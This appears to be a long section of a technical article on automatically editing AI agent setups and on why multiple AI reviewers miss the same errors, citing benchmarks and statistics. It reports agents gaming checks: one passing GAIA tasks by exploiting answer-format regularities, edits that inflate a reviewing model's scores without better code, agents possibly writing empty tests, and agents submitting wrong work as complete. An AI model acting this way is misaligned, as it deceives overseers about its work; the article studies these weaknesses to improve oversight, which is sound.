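These checks take a few minutes and don't require a model, but they don't show how agents will react to the new error. In a project with no tests, an agent might give up, or write an empty test to make the error go away. B's earlier reruns suggest that the repair helps with credit notes, but they covered only one task, so the maintainer still needs to run the agent on others.

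### Systems that edit setups automatically

Several research systems hand the maintainer's job to a model. HarnessX, which uses Claude Opus 4.6 for this, repeats the following steps for up to 15 rounds:

1. The working agent attempts every task, and a fixed checker marks the results.
2. The editing model condenses the traces, which can run to 10 million tokens per round, into short summaries.
3. It lists the failing tasks, the edits it has already tried, and the kinds of edit it has not tried.
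4. It writes one or more edited setups and predicts which tasks each will fix or break.
5. It reviews the candidates and ranks the ones it considers worth adopting.
6. A program that doesn't use a model checks them in that order and accepts the first that passes. One of its checks rejects any candidate that fails a task the system had solved before.

The HarnessX team measured the average gain of 14.5 points against fixed setups that it built from published prompts and tool definitions. The gain is the difference between the starting score and the best round's score, on the same tasks that the system used for editing. The paper acknowledges that choosing the best round and reusing those tasks can both inflate the result. On a set of 55 software issues, for example, GPT-5.4 went from 45.5% to 63.6% in the third round, which counts as a gain of about 18 points, but its score had fallen to 50.9%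 by the fifth round.

On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, GPT-5.4 started at 73.8% and ended at 49.5%. This is surprising for a system that is supposed to reject any edit that breaks a solved task. The explanation in the paper is that each task gets two attempts and counts as solved if either succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the task counts as solved with probability

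1 − (1 − p)²

An edit that lowers p from 90% to 60% lowers this figure only from 99% to 84%. The check will usually miss such a loss, and the losses add up over several edits.

HarnessX did much better, finishing at 87.4%, when it could keep several setups and send each task to the one that had worked best on similar tasks. But these were still tasks it had already seen. A new task would go to the setup with the best overall record, so 87.4% isn't a good forecast for new work. *DarwinX* (2026) also argues that small losses accumulate in HarnessX even with separate setups.

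Most teams don't have a checker that knows the right answers. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agents in the Dark*, present Retrospective Harness Optimization (RHO), which uses only records of past work. Codex with GPT-5.5 did all the solving, judging and editing in their experiments. RHO picks ten past tasks that are difficult and varied, then has the agent attempt each one three times. The agent looks for mistakes within each attempt and disagreements between attempts, and writes three edited setups. It reruns the ten tasks with each setup and compares every new run with one from the original setup. The score of a candidate is

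S = average preference for its run over the original run, across the ten tasks

The candidate with the highest S replaces the original if S is above zero. Pan and colleagues then measured the pass rate on separate test tasks:

| Test set | Original setup | Chosen candidate | Average of three candidates | Worst candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (long software tasks) | 59% | 78% | 79% | 73% |
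| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 71% | 76% | 74% | 71% |
| GAIA-2 (office-type tasks) | 29% | 37% | 34% | 32% |

The 19-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is large for a single round. The new setup included a tool that finds compilers in unusual places and flags temporary files that would spoil a patch. The agent also spent more of its steps checking its work. Meta-Harness, a system that selects edits by their scores on tasks with known answers, reached 62% after one round and 80% after ten. Its first round took less than half as many agent calls as RHO, and all ten took about three times as many.

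The setup for SWE-Bench Pro also includes a skill that makes the gain harder to interpret, which Pan and colleagues summarise as "Reuse a proven fix from history". This is sensible advice for ordinary work, but the benchmark consists of changes that programmers have already made. If the agent could find the real fix in a project's history, some of the gain would come from looking up answers.

OpenAI leaves more of the decision to people. In its demonstration, an agent answers questions about a fictional company that a buyer is considering. People and a model comment on five traced runs. One comment might be that the agent presented a sales team's estimate as an official figure. A model then turns the comments into tests. Another program ranks possible changes and writes instructions for Codex, which edits the setup. OpenAI says a common starting point is to have a developer approve changes,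 with more automation once the team trusts the tests.

Five runs on made-up data illustrate the process but can't establish how much it helps. The tests come from comments on those same runs, so passing them would show only that the agent no longer makes the known mistakes. The team would need other tasks to find out whether the agent works better in general.

### The acceptance test

Like many similar systems, HarnessX measures its gains on the tasks it used for editing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They also want such systems compared with simple searches on each task, because an agent that gets many attempts at a task can score higher without any change to its setup.

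A reasonable test of a repair goes like this:

1. Set aside tasks that played no part in finding the fault or writing the repair.
2. Run the old and new setups on each of these tasks, with the same model and the same limits on time and cost.
3. Compare the results task by task, and count the tasks that the change fixed separately from those it broke.
4. Rerun the broken tasks several times with both setups to see which are real regressions.
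5. Compare the number of steps and the cost as well as the pass rates.

The model has to stay the same because otherwise a better model could account for the gain. A result for one model may not hold for another. On ALFWorld, HarnessX raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 11.2 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's by 44.0.

Tasks are no longer unseen once someone uses their results to choose between repairs. *ActiveSaddler* (2026) therefore uses development tasks to select edits and check for regressions, and keeps a separate set of tasks for the final measurement.

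Suppose the maintainer runs A on 100 unseen tasks with the old test tool and again with the repaired one, and passes rise from 60 to 68.

| Invented counts | Passes with repaired tool | Fails with repaired tool |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with old tool | 56 | 4 |
| Fails with old tool | 12 | 28 |

The 84 tasks with the same result both times don't help to decide which tool is better. McNemar's test looks only at the other 16. If the repair made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like 16 tosses of a coin. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sequences, and 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517 of them contain four breaks or fewer. Doubling this to include results that are equally lopsided in the other direction gives

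p = 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 = 0.077

A repair with no effect would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about 7.7% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the gain is promising but not yet clear. If the same proportions held on 200 tasks (24 fixed and 8 broken), p would be 0.007. Running 20 tasks five times each would give less evidence than running 100 different tasks, because repeated runs of a task tend to have the same result.

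The rise from 60 to 68 could also have come about in other ways:

| Fixed | Broken | Net gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.215 |

Readers given only the two pass rates can't see these differences or tell which tasks broke, and four broken invoices may matter more than twelve corrected log messages.

Some of the four breaks may be due to chance, since results vary even between identical runs. A rule that allows no regressions is therefore too strict for single runs. If each of the 60 passing tasks has a 5% chance of failing on a rerun, all of them will pass again only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰), so the rule would reject a harmless change about 95% of the time.

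A looser rule can let in useless changes. According to *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026), a system called Self-Harness divides its tasks into two groups and accepts an edit if the number of passes rises in at least one group and falls in neither. Suppose an edit has no effect, and the number of passes in each group rises by chance 45% of the time, falls 45% of the time and stays the same 10% of the time. The rule would accept that edit 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 29% of the time. A system that tries many edits would accept quite a few useless ones, so it still needs the final measurement on separate tasks.

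How much certainty the maintainer needs depends on the repair. "No failures" is a wrong answer when no tests have run, so she should adopt the new error message even at p = 0.077, unless the reruns reveal a serious regression. If the four broken tasks are projects without tests, she can adjust the message and try again on fresh tasks. But it would be reasonable to ask for clearer evidence before adopting a longer description that makes every task more expensive.

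### When a reviewing agent's score decides

If a team without known answers has B score A's work under both setups and keeps the setup with the higher score, the edits start to follow B's preferences. Suppose B gives higher scores to reports that list many checks. An instruction to list more checks will raise the score whether or not the code gets better, and the editing system will keep it. After many rounds, the setup could be full of instructions that raise B's scores without helping the customer.

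B's mistakes also affect which setup is chosen. One candidate setup might lead A to round only the invoice total, as the customer wants. B mistakenly treats rounding each line as correct, so it would mark this setup down and might reject the only candidate that got the rounding right.

The results for RHO suggest that letting a model choose among candidates may add little, even when the edits are good. On SWE-Bench Pro, the chosen candidate scored one point below the average of the three. Pan and colleagues emphasise that RHO avoided the worst candidate on all three test sets, but a random choice would do so about 30% of the time, or (2/3)³. Most of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro evidently came from writing useful edits, since even the worst candidate scored 14 points above the original setup.

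RHO's threshold of zero is also easy to pass by luck. If all three edits were useless, the original run and the three new ones would be four equally good attempts at each task, and at least one candidate would look better than the original about three times out of four. In *TTHE*, Nie (2026) calls the reliability of such substitute scores a central challenge for systems that improve agents without known answers.

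A reviewing model can flag a problem with a bad edit and still approve it. Before HarnessX added the sixth reminder to the telecom agent's rules, its reviewing model flagged that the five earlier edits were of the same kind. It approved the sixth anyway because the earlier ones had mostly worked as predicted and it had no record of regressions.

Agents can also exploit fixed checkers. In another HarnessX run, an edit raised the GAIA score from 74.8% to 79.6%, but the traces later showed that the agent had passed some of the newly solved tasks by exploiting regularities in the answer format instead of finding the information. The system then limited the new tool to tasks where it could check the result in a second way. This is a reason to read the traces of some newly passing tasks as well as the broken ones.

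A reviewing agent is still useful for suggesting repairs and deciding which to test first. To decide which repairs to accept, the team should obtain correct results for at least a sample of tasks and track the pass rate alongside B's score. If B's score keeps rising and the pass rate doesn't, the edits are probably just matching B's preferences. Pan and colleagues recommend full logs, and human approval for sensitive edits, because when a model chooses a setup by its own preferences, a mistaken preference can become permanent.

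## Why two agents miss the same errors

Agents tend to miss the same errors, as A and B did with the rounding rule, so adding reviewers helps less than it would if they missed errors independently. Two independent reviewers who each miss 30% of errors would both miss only 9%, and a third would cut that to 2.7%. Agents can miss the same errors for at least four reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

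### Four causes

| Cause | In the billing example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training | Both models take "round the tax on invoices" to mean each line | The model |
| The same incomplete information | The request doesn't say at which point to round | The inputs |
| The same faulty tool | B checks the code with A's test tool and also gets "no failures" | The tools |
| One agent sees the other's conclusion before judging | B reads A's report that the code is correct, then approves it after a quick look | The order of work |

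These changes can't replace one another. If the team runs B on a different model, B still reads the same ambiguous sentence and uses the same broken tool. If the customer explains the rounding rule, both agents can apply it, whatever models they run on.

Changing the order of work removes the fourth cause, since an agent can't copy a verdict it hasn't seen. Changing the tool works only if the new one doesn't share the faulty part. If A's test tool and B's command line both read the folder name from the same configuration file, a wrong name in that file sends both to the wrong folder. Similar training is the hardest cause to remove, because even models from different developers learn from much of the same material.

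A shared miss can have more than one cause. The rounding mistake happened because a sentence in the request was ambiguous and both models tended to read it the same way. A clearer request or a model that tended to read it differently could have exposed the problem.

### How many errors both reviewers miss

Let m1 and m2 be the shares of errors that two reviewers miss, and c the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

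m1·m2 + c·sqrt(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

The first term is what two independent reviewers would both miss, and the second is the excess over that. The excess is zero when c is 0, and the two reviewers miss exactly the same errors when c is 1.

Suppose there are 200 errors and each reviewer misses 30% of them, or 60. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 200 = 18 errors, so the second reviewer catches 42 of the first one's 60 misses. If the correlation between their misses, c, is 0.5, both miss (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21) × 200 = 39 errors, so the second catches 21. When the miss rates are equal, the second reviewer catches 1 − c times as many of the first one's misses as an independent reviewer would.

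Song's study of planted errors provides real counts for the same calculation. Out of 150 errors, one review by Claude found 56 and one by GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Claude therefore missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, about 94 × 86 / 150 = 54 errors would have been missed by both. The actual number was 65, a correlation of about 0.31.

That figure is rough. The Claude review was the best of three, and the other two found only 37 and 29 errors. Some of the 65 shared misses may also come from the matching script, because an error that is hard for the script to match would count as missed by every reviewer.

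Assuming independence can also make a team badly underestimate how many errors remain. A standard way to estimate a total from two overlapping samples, which biologists use to count fish in a lake, is to multiply the sample sizes and divide by the overlap. For Song's two reviews this gives 56 × 64 / 35 = 102 errors. The reviewers had found 85 between them, so a team relying on this estimate would expect about 17 more, when 65 actually remained.

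### Errors that are hard for everyone

If B copies A's verdict on a random half of the errors and judges the rest independently, the correlation c is exactly 0.5. Two reviewers who never communicate can also have a correlation of 0.5.

Suppose that 92 of the 200 errors are hard, and each reviewer has a 65% chance of missing any one of them. Neither ever misses the other 108. Each reviewer then misses about 60 errors, or 30%, as before, and about 39 errors are missed by both (0.65 × 0.65 × 92). They overlap because the same errors are hard for both reviewers, even though neither influences the other and their chances of missing any particular error are independent.

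Eckhardt and Lee worked this out in 1985 for programs that separate teams write from the same specification. In their model, each input has a difficulty, which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two programs both fail on that input with a probability equal to the difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

joint failure rate = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

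In the example, the mean is 0.3 and the variance is about 0.105, so the joint failure rate is 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195, or 39 out of 200. Since a variance can't be negative, two programs from the same pool can't, on average, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs developed by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In theory, a well-chosen pair could fail together less often than if their failures were independent. This is a reason to choose review methods with different weaknesses, such as reading the code and running it.

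In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programmers worked without communicating, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the experimenters ran it on a million random cases. Programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

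Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million new cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures were independent.

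The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification requires. The answer depends on the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be enormous even though a much smaller one would contain them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by agents from several developers. Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 158 pairs of programs written by different agents, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

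When every possible group of three programs voted, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. Over half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which the other two members of its group could usually outvote. But the worst groups still failed 419 times, because two of their three members shared a mistake.

### How alike the models are

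*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the subject. It covers over 350 models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a task in which models rated job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

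The 60% is a share of only the cases in which both models were wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong. It matters for review because two agents that give the same wrong answer appear to confirm each other, whereas if their wrong answers differed, a person could see that something needed checking.

Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

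Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their answers were independent. Nine models judged free-text answers from other models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

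A shared developer only partly explains shared errors, since models from different developers also make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

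Both studies used models that are now old, but newer models' errors still overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The average correlation was 0.20 for five small open models, which were right 66% of the time on average.

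With two judges who are each wrong 8% of the time, the formula gives about 6 shared errors per 1,000 pairs if they are independent and about 48 if c is 0.56. Hossain and colleagues observed shared errors at 7.7 times the independent rate. They also calculate how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

The three leading models come to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges. (This describes the amount of statistical evidence in their votes and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.)

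Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlations among the leading models. However, the researchers measured difficulty by how often the small models failed, and a question that is easy for small models can still mislead all the large ones. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Eckhardt and Lee, though it seems to. Mistakes in the benchmark would also make errors coincide, because three judges who correctly reject a wrong label would all count as wrong. The experiment shows that the errors coincide but doesn't identify the reason.

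Two other tests also found that models make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). A calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3%. Measuring reviewers two at a time can therefore understate how often a large group misses the same error, although with only 17 such problems, much of the difference could be due to chance.

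### Missing information and shared tools

A reviewer sometimes knows a rule that nobody wrote down. Zietsman (2026) planted a bug that broke an industry rule in each of five Python functions, then gave four reviewing tools the code without the rules. Each tool reviewed each function five times. The table gives the number of reviews that found the bug.

| Rule | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
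|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity charges | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the fuel function, Zietsman had swapped the reserves for jets and piston aircraft. Claude gave the swapped values as the official rule in all five reviews, while Gemini caught the mistake every time, so changing the model was enough to find the error. The medical rule forbids using a code for the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis. None of the 20 reviews mentioned this rule, and a fifth model might have missed it too, so someone had to supply it.

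Zietsman noticed the importance of inputs by accident. In an earlier experiment, the functions' descriptions stated the rules, so the reviewer could find a bug by comparing the code with the description. Zietsman replaced those descriptions and started again. This is a small demonstration by one author who chose the bugs to make a point, and two of the four tools used Claude models. It still shows that agents can miss one bug because of their training and another because they lack information.

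A rule that exists only inside a company is even harder to check, because no model could have learned it from public text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that however many models review the work, they judge it against a specification they did not write. Agents can at least ask about an ambiguous sentence. It would help to have B list the readings of each requirement that would lead to different code, before it decides which one A followed.

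Shared tools have the same effect, which can be large. Suppose that 40 of the 200 errors show up only when the tests run, and that both reviewers miss all 40 because their shared tool doesn't run tests. If each also independently misses 20 of the remaining 160, they will both miss another two or three. Each reviewer still has a miss rate of 30%, but they miss about 42 errors together instead of 18. A working test tool could recover all 40, but adding a second model without one can't.

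This is why B's plain command line was more useful than a second opinion from a more capable model. At least one reviewer should get the important evidence without using the writer's tool, for example by counting the rows in the database instead of trusting the table that the tool returned.

### Tests that repeat the mistake in the code

Agents often write tests for their own code. In the billing example, A might write a test with three invoice lines that each carry 33.4 cents of tax, and expect a total of 99 cents. The code passes, and anyone who sees that result will take it as evidence that the rounding is right, although the test is based on the same misreading as the code.

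Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty solutions to programming tasks from five models and had the models write tests for them. A fault counted as found if at least one test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct version. When a model wrote the tests in the same conversation, after the faulty code, the tests found about 14% of the faults. When it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone, they found 25%.

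A new conversation doesn't help if the model can still see the code. In another comparison, every model started fresh, but some received the faulty code along with the description. Their tests found a share of the faults about 13 percentage points lower than tests based on the description alone. Giving them both the description and the code was hardly better than giving them only the code. Asking the model to reason step by step or to question its own tests didn't solve the problem.

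The researchers found that neither the number of tests nor the amount of code the tests ran explained the result. Tests written with the code in view often reached the faulty part but didn't expose the fault, which suggests that they checked for the wrong result. Tests written from the description still missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had deliberately kept solutions whose faults were hard to detect.

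In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) found the same effect with real bugs from Java projects. They had 11 models write tests for 318 pieces of code, once from the buggy version and once from the repaired one, then ran every test on both versions.

| What the model saw | Tests that expect the bug | Tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
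| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Only a description that the model derived from the buggy code | 2.69% | 4.50% |

A test that expects the bug passes on the buggy code and fails on the repaired code. Models that were better at exposing bugs when they saw the repaired code also wrote more tests that expected the bug when they saw the buggy code. Models that understand code better therefore seem more likely to treat whatever the code does as intended.

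The last row shows a partial remedy for projects without a written specification. The model first describes what the code is supposed to do, then writes tests without seeing the code. With this method, at least one test exposed a bug in 73 pieces of code on average, up from 45. Adding the description but leaving the code in view helped much less.

For the billing code, a separate session should write the tests from the customer's request before it sees A's change. That would help with the credit notes, since a model that hasn't seen A's code has no reason to write a test that expects added tax on a refund. It probably wouldn't help with the rounding, because the same model would again write a test that expects 99 cents. Writing the tests first removes the influence of A's code, but not the other causes of shared errors.

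### Seeing the other agent's verdict

The direct evidence that agents go along with earlier verdicts is thinner. Song recounts a pilot in which a verifier and then a director checked a worker agent's output. When they could see earlier conclusions, they only confirmed them. The pilot comes from one of Song's unreviewed preprints. Zietsman cites a study by Pappu and colleagues in which teams of different models performed up to 37.6% worse than their best member, even when the team knew which member was the expert. Zietsman reports that the agents sought consensus instead of relying on the expert.

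These results fit with the tests that repeat a bug and the shared memories in which agents repeated a false belief. In each case, the next agent works partly from an earlier agent's output. The results don't show how large the effect would be when a current model reviews another agent's code.

A team can fairly easily test whether another agent's approval influences agent B's reviews. The team has B review a set of changes with known errors, each several times, half the time with a note that another agent has approved the change. If B rejects fewer changes when it sees the note, it is giving weight to an approval that contains no evidence.

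Whatever the result, there is little reason to show B A's verdict first. The software can save B's verdict before revealing A's. Discussion can still be useful at that point, because A may have seen something B missed. But the record should keep B's first verdict, and B should have to name the new evidence if it changes its mind. Otherwise nobody sees the original disagreement, which might have led someone to ask the customer.

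### What a second model still adds

A second model still helps. In Song's experiment, Claude found 21 of the errors that GPT-5.4 missed. A reviewer with the same record as Claude, but whose misses were independent of GPT-5.4's, would have found about 32, so Claude added roughly two thirds as much. The gain would have been smaller with either of the weaker Claude runs.

Reviews by different models also overlapped less than repeated reviews by the same model. On average, two new sessions of Claude shared 52% of the errors that either had found. Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46%, and Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash shared 37%. The last figure is lower partly because Flash found fewer errors.

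Using agents from different developers may reduce shared errors less than one would expect. In a group of 15 models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within the same family and 0.46 between families on a mixed set of questions. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models made programs more reliable, but by less than half as much as would be expected if the models' errors were independent. The result depended heavily on which models they combined.

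Models that differ in ability can make less similar errors. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between the errors of leading models and small open models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the mixed group was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The small models made many more mistakes than the leading ones.

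Voting is a poor way to use a second reviewer. On the questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer lost the vote whenever too few models shared it.

If one agent reports that credit notes have the wrong sign and supplies a failing test, someone can check the report by running the test, even if nine other agents approved the change. The team should collect the findings of all its reviewers and check each one, instead of counting how many reviewers agree. This takes more time because every reviewer also adds false alarms, but it catches errors that only one agent found.

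To see whether a second reviewer is worth the cost, a team can run both reviewers on the same set of known errors and count how many only the second one finds. The set should include errors neither reviewer has reported, such as faults customers discovered later. If it contains only errors the agents found themselves, it will have no shared misses, and the pair will look better than it is.

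## Errors that need a check from outside the agents

Agent A, its tests and Agent B all missed the rounding mistake in the billing code, but the customer could have spotted it on a single invoice. An outside check uses evidence of correctness that doesn't come from the agents' own judgement. Examples include showing the customer an invoice, running tests that other people wrote, and observing how the code behaves in real use.

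*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures how coding agents perform without such checks. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, turns the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. A model wrote each request from the tests that the developers had added at that point in the project's history, and the agents never saw those tests. An agent started each request in a new conversation, working on the code it had left after the previous request. A separate program then ran the hidden tests and issued the next request without telling the agent the result.

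Ten models completed 51% of the chains on average, where completing a chain means that the final code passes every hidden test. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39%. When the models received requests one at a time, they completed 95%, but in a chain they built on mistakes they hadn't detected. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code, and only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed passed again later. The requests that follow a mistake also tend to be harder, but that explains only part of the difference. When three of the models tried the same requests on the developers' own code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often, although for one of the three this could be chance.

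The agents ran tests on 97% of requests, but submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% versus 8.6%). Cuadron and Gupta use the term "silent miss" for wrong work that an agent submits as complete, and 59% of the silent misses followed a clean test run.

### Ten models review finished code

A second agent might catch what the first one missed, so Cuadron and Gupta also tested the ten models as reviewers. They took 109 wrong implementations from each model's work and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model reviewed all 2,180 implementations.

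Each review took place in a fresh copy of the environment, where the reviewer could write and run tests. The reviewer had up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of tool time, and could accept, reject or abstain. It didn't know who had written the code, and it didn't have the hidden tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
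| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 | 8.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 | 3.9% |
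| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 | 3.7% |

(Some reviews ended without a verdict. These count against the reviewer in J, which is why J can be lower than the two columns before it suggest.)

Seven of the ten reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, the GPT models, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. On average, the ten reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

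The last column shows how often a reviewer rejected the wrong version and accepted its correct twin. GPT-6 Astra did so for 8.6% of pairs. Since its J is only 0.01, it must have accepted the wrong version and rejected the correct one in nearly as many pairs. It gave both versions the same verdict in most pairs, so its verdicts apparently depended more on the request than on whether the code was right.

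Being able to run the code made little difference. The reviewers' own tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, but they failed on the wrong version and passed on the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs.

The strict reviewers were also much more likely to accept wrong code when it was their own, even though they weren't told that it was. Each GPT model accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of the other models'. A reviewer may recognise its own style, or it may misread the request the same way it did when it wrote the code.

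### Why these errors are harder to find

Reviewers did much better in some of the experiments described earlier. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 fixed most of GPT-5.5's failing drafts, but those were quick first drafts, so some of the errors were probably easy to find. In Song's study, the errors were added to finished work, so the writer never had a chance to remove them. In BOBA-Bench, the writers had already tested their code and fixed the errors they found, so the remaining errors were ones they had missed.

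Suppose a writer makes 100 errors and finds 80 of them before submitting. A reviewer who looks for errors in much the same way might find 66 of those 80 and 4 of the other 20. This reviewer's recall would be 70% on the first draft but only 20% on the submitted work. Reviewers may have accepted so many of the wrong Django patches for the same reason, since those patches had already passed a round of tests.

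Reviewers may also lack information about what the code did before. In 44% of the chains with a failure, the first failure was a regression, and most of these regressions broke something the same agent had built for an earlier request. In cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels placed above a function, and each had to work alone. Request 9 asked for decorators that could be combined, and didn't mention using one alone. GPT-5.6 started request 9 in a new conversation, saw that the latest change had added the decorators, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". Its new version passed the one new hidden test but broke two from request 8. A reviewer who compared that code only with request 9 would have had no reason to object.

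Some of the code labelled wrong may also have been correct. A model that reran doubtful cases confirmed that in 795 of the 4,787 failures (17%), a hidden test was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. If 17% of the implementations labelled wrong in the review experiment were also mislabelled, and Opus 5.5 accepted all of those, it would still have accepted 72% of the implementations that were actually wrong. This correction is rough because no person checked the labels, and two models that labelled an earlier set of failures agreed on the cause only 55% of the time.

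### What this means for 1,000 changes

Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes that agents have written and tested, and 50 are wrong. A lenient reviewer rejects 15% of the wrong changes and 5% of the correct ones, while a strict reviewer rejects 60% and 50%, respectively.

| Invented example | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes caught (of 50) | 7.5 | 30 |
| Wrong changes missed | 42.5 | 20 |
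| False alarms (of 950) | 47.5 | 475 |
| Precision | 14% | 6% |
| Time spent on false alarms, at 15 minutes each | 12 hours | 119 hours |

Both reviewers have a J of 0.10. The lenient one misses most of the errors, but its 55 rejections are still worth reading because they contain more wrong changes than the 2.75 or so expected in 55 changes picked at random. The strict one catches 22.5 more errors and raises 427.5 more false alarms. Only 5% of those 450 additional rejections are wrong changes, the same share as among all the changes, so the team would do just as well if it kept the lenient reviewer and inspected another 450 changes at random.

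### What one message from outside can repair

BOBA-Bench also shows how much a little outside information helps. In another set of runs, whenever a request left a hidden test failing, the agent received the request again with a message that external verification had failed. It then had one chance to repair the code before the next request. (A failure on the twentieth request got no repair.)

The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gain was 22 points for GLM-5.3 but only 1 point for GPT-5.6, and for three of the ten models it could be due to chance. When the researchers restarted three models in new conversations on the same broken code without telling them about the failure, the next request failed about as often as before, or slightly more often.

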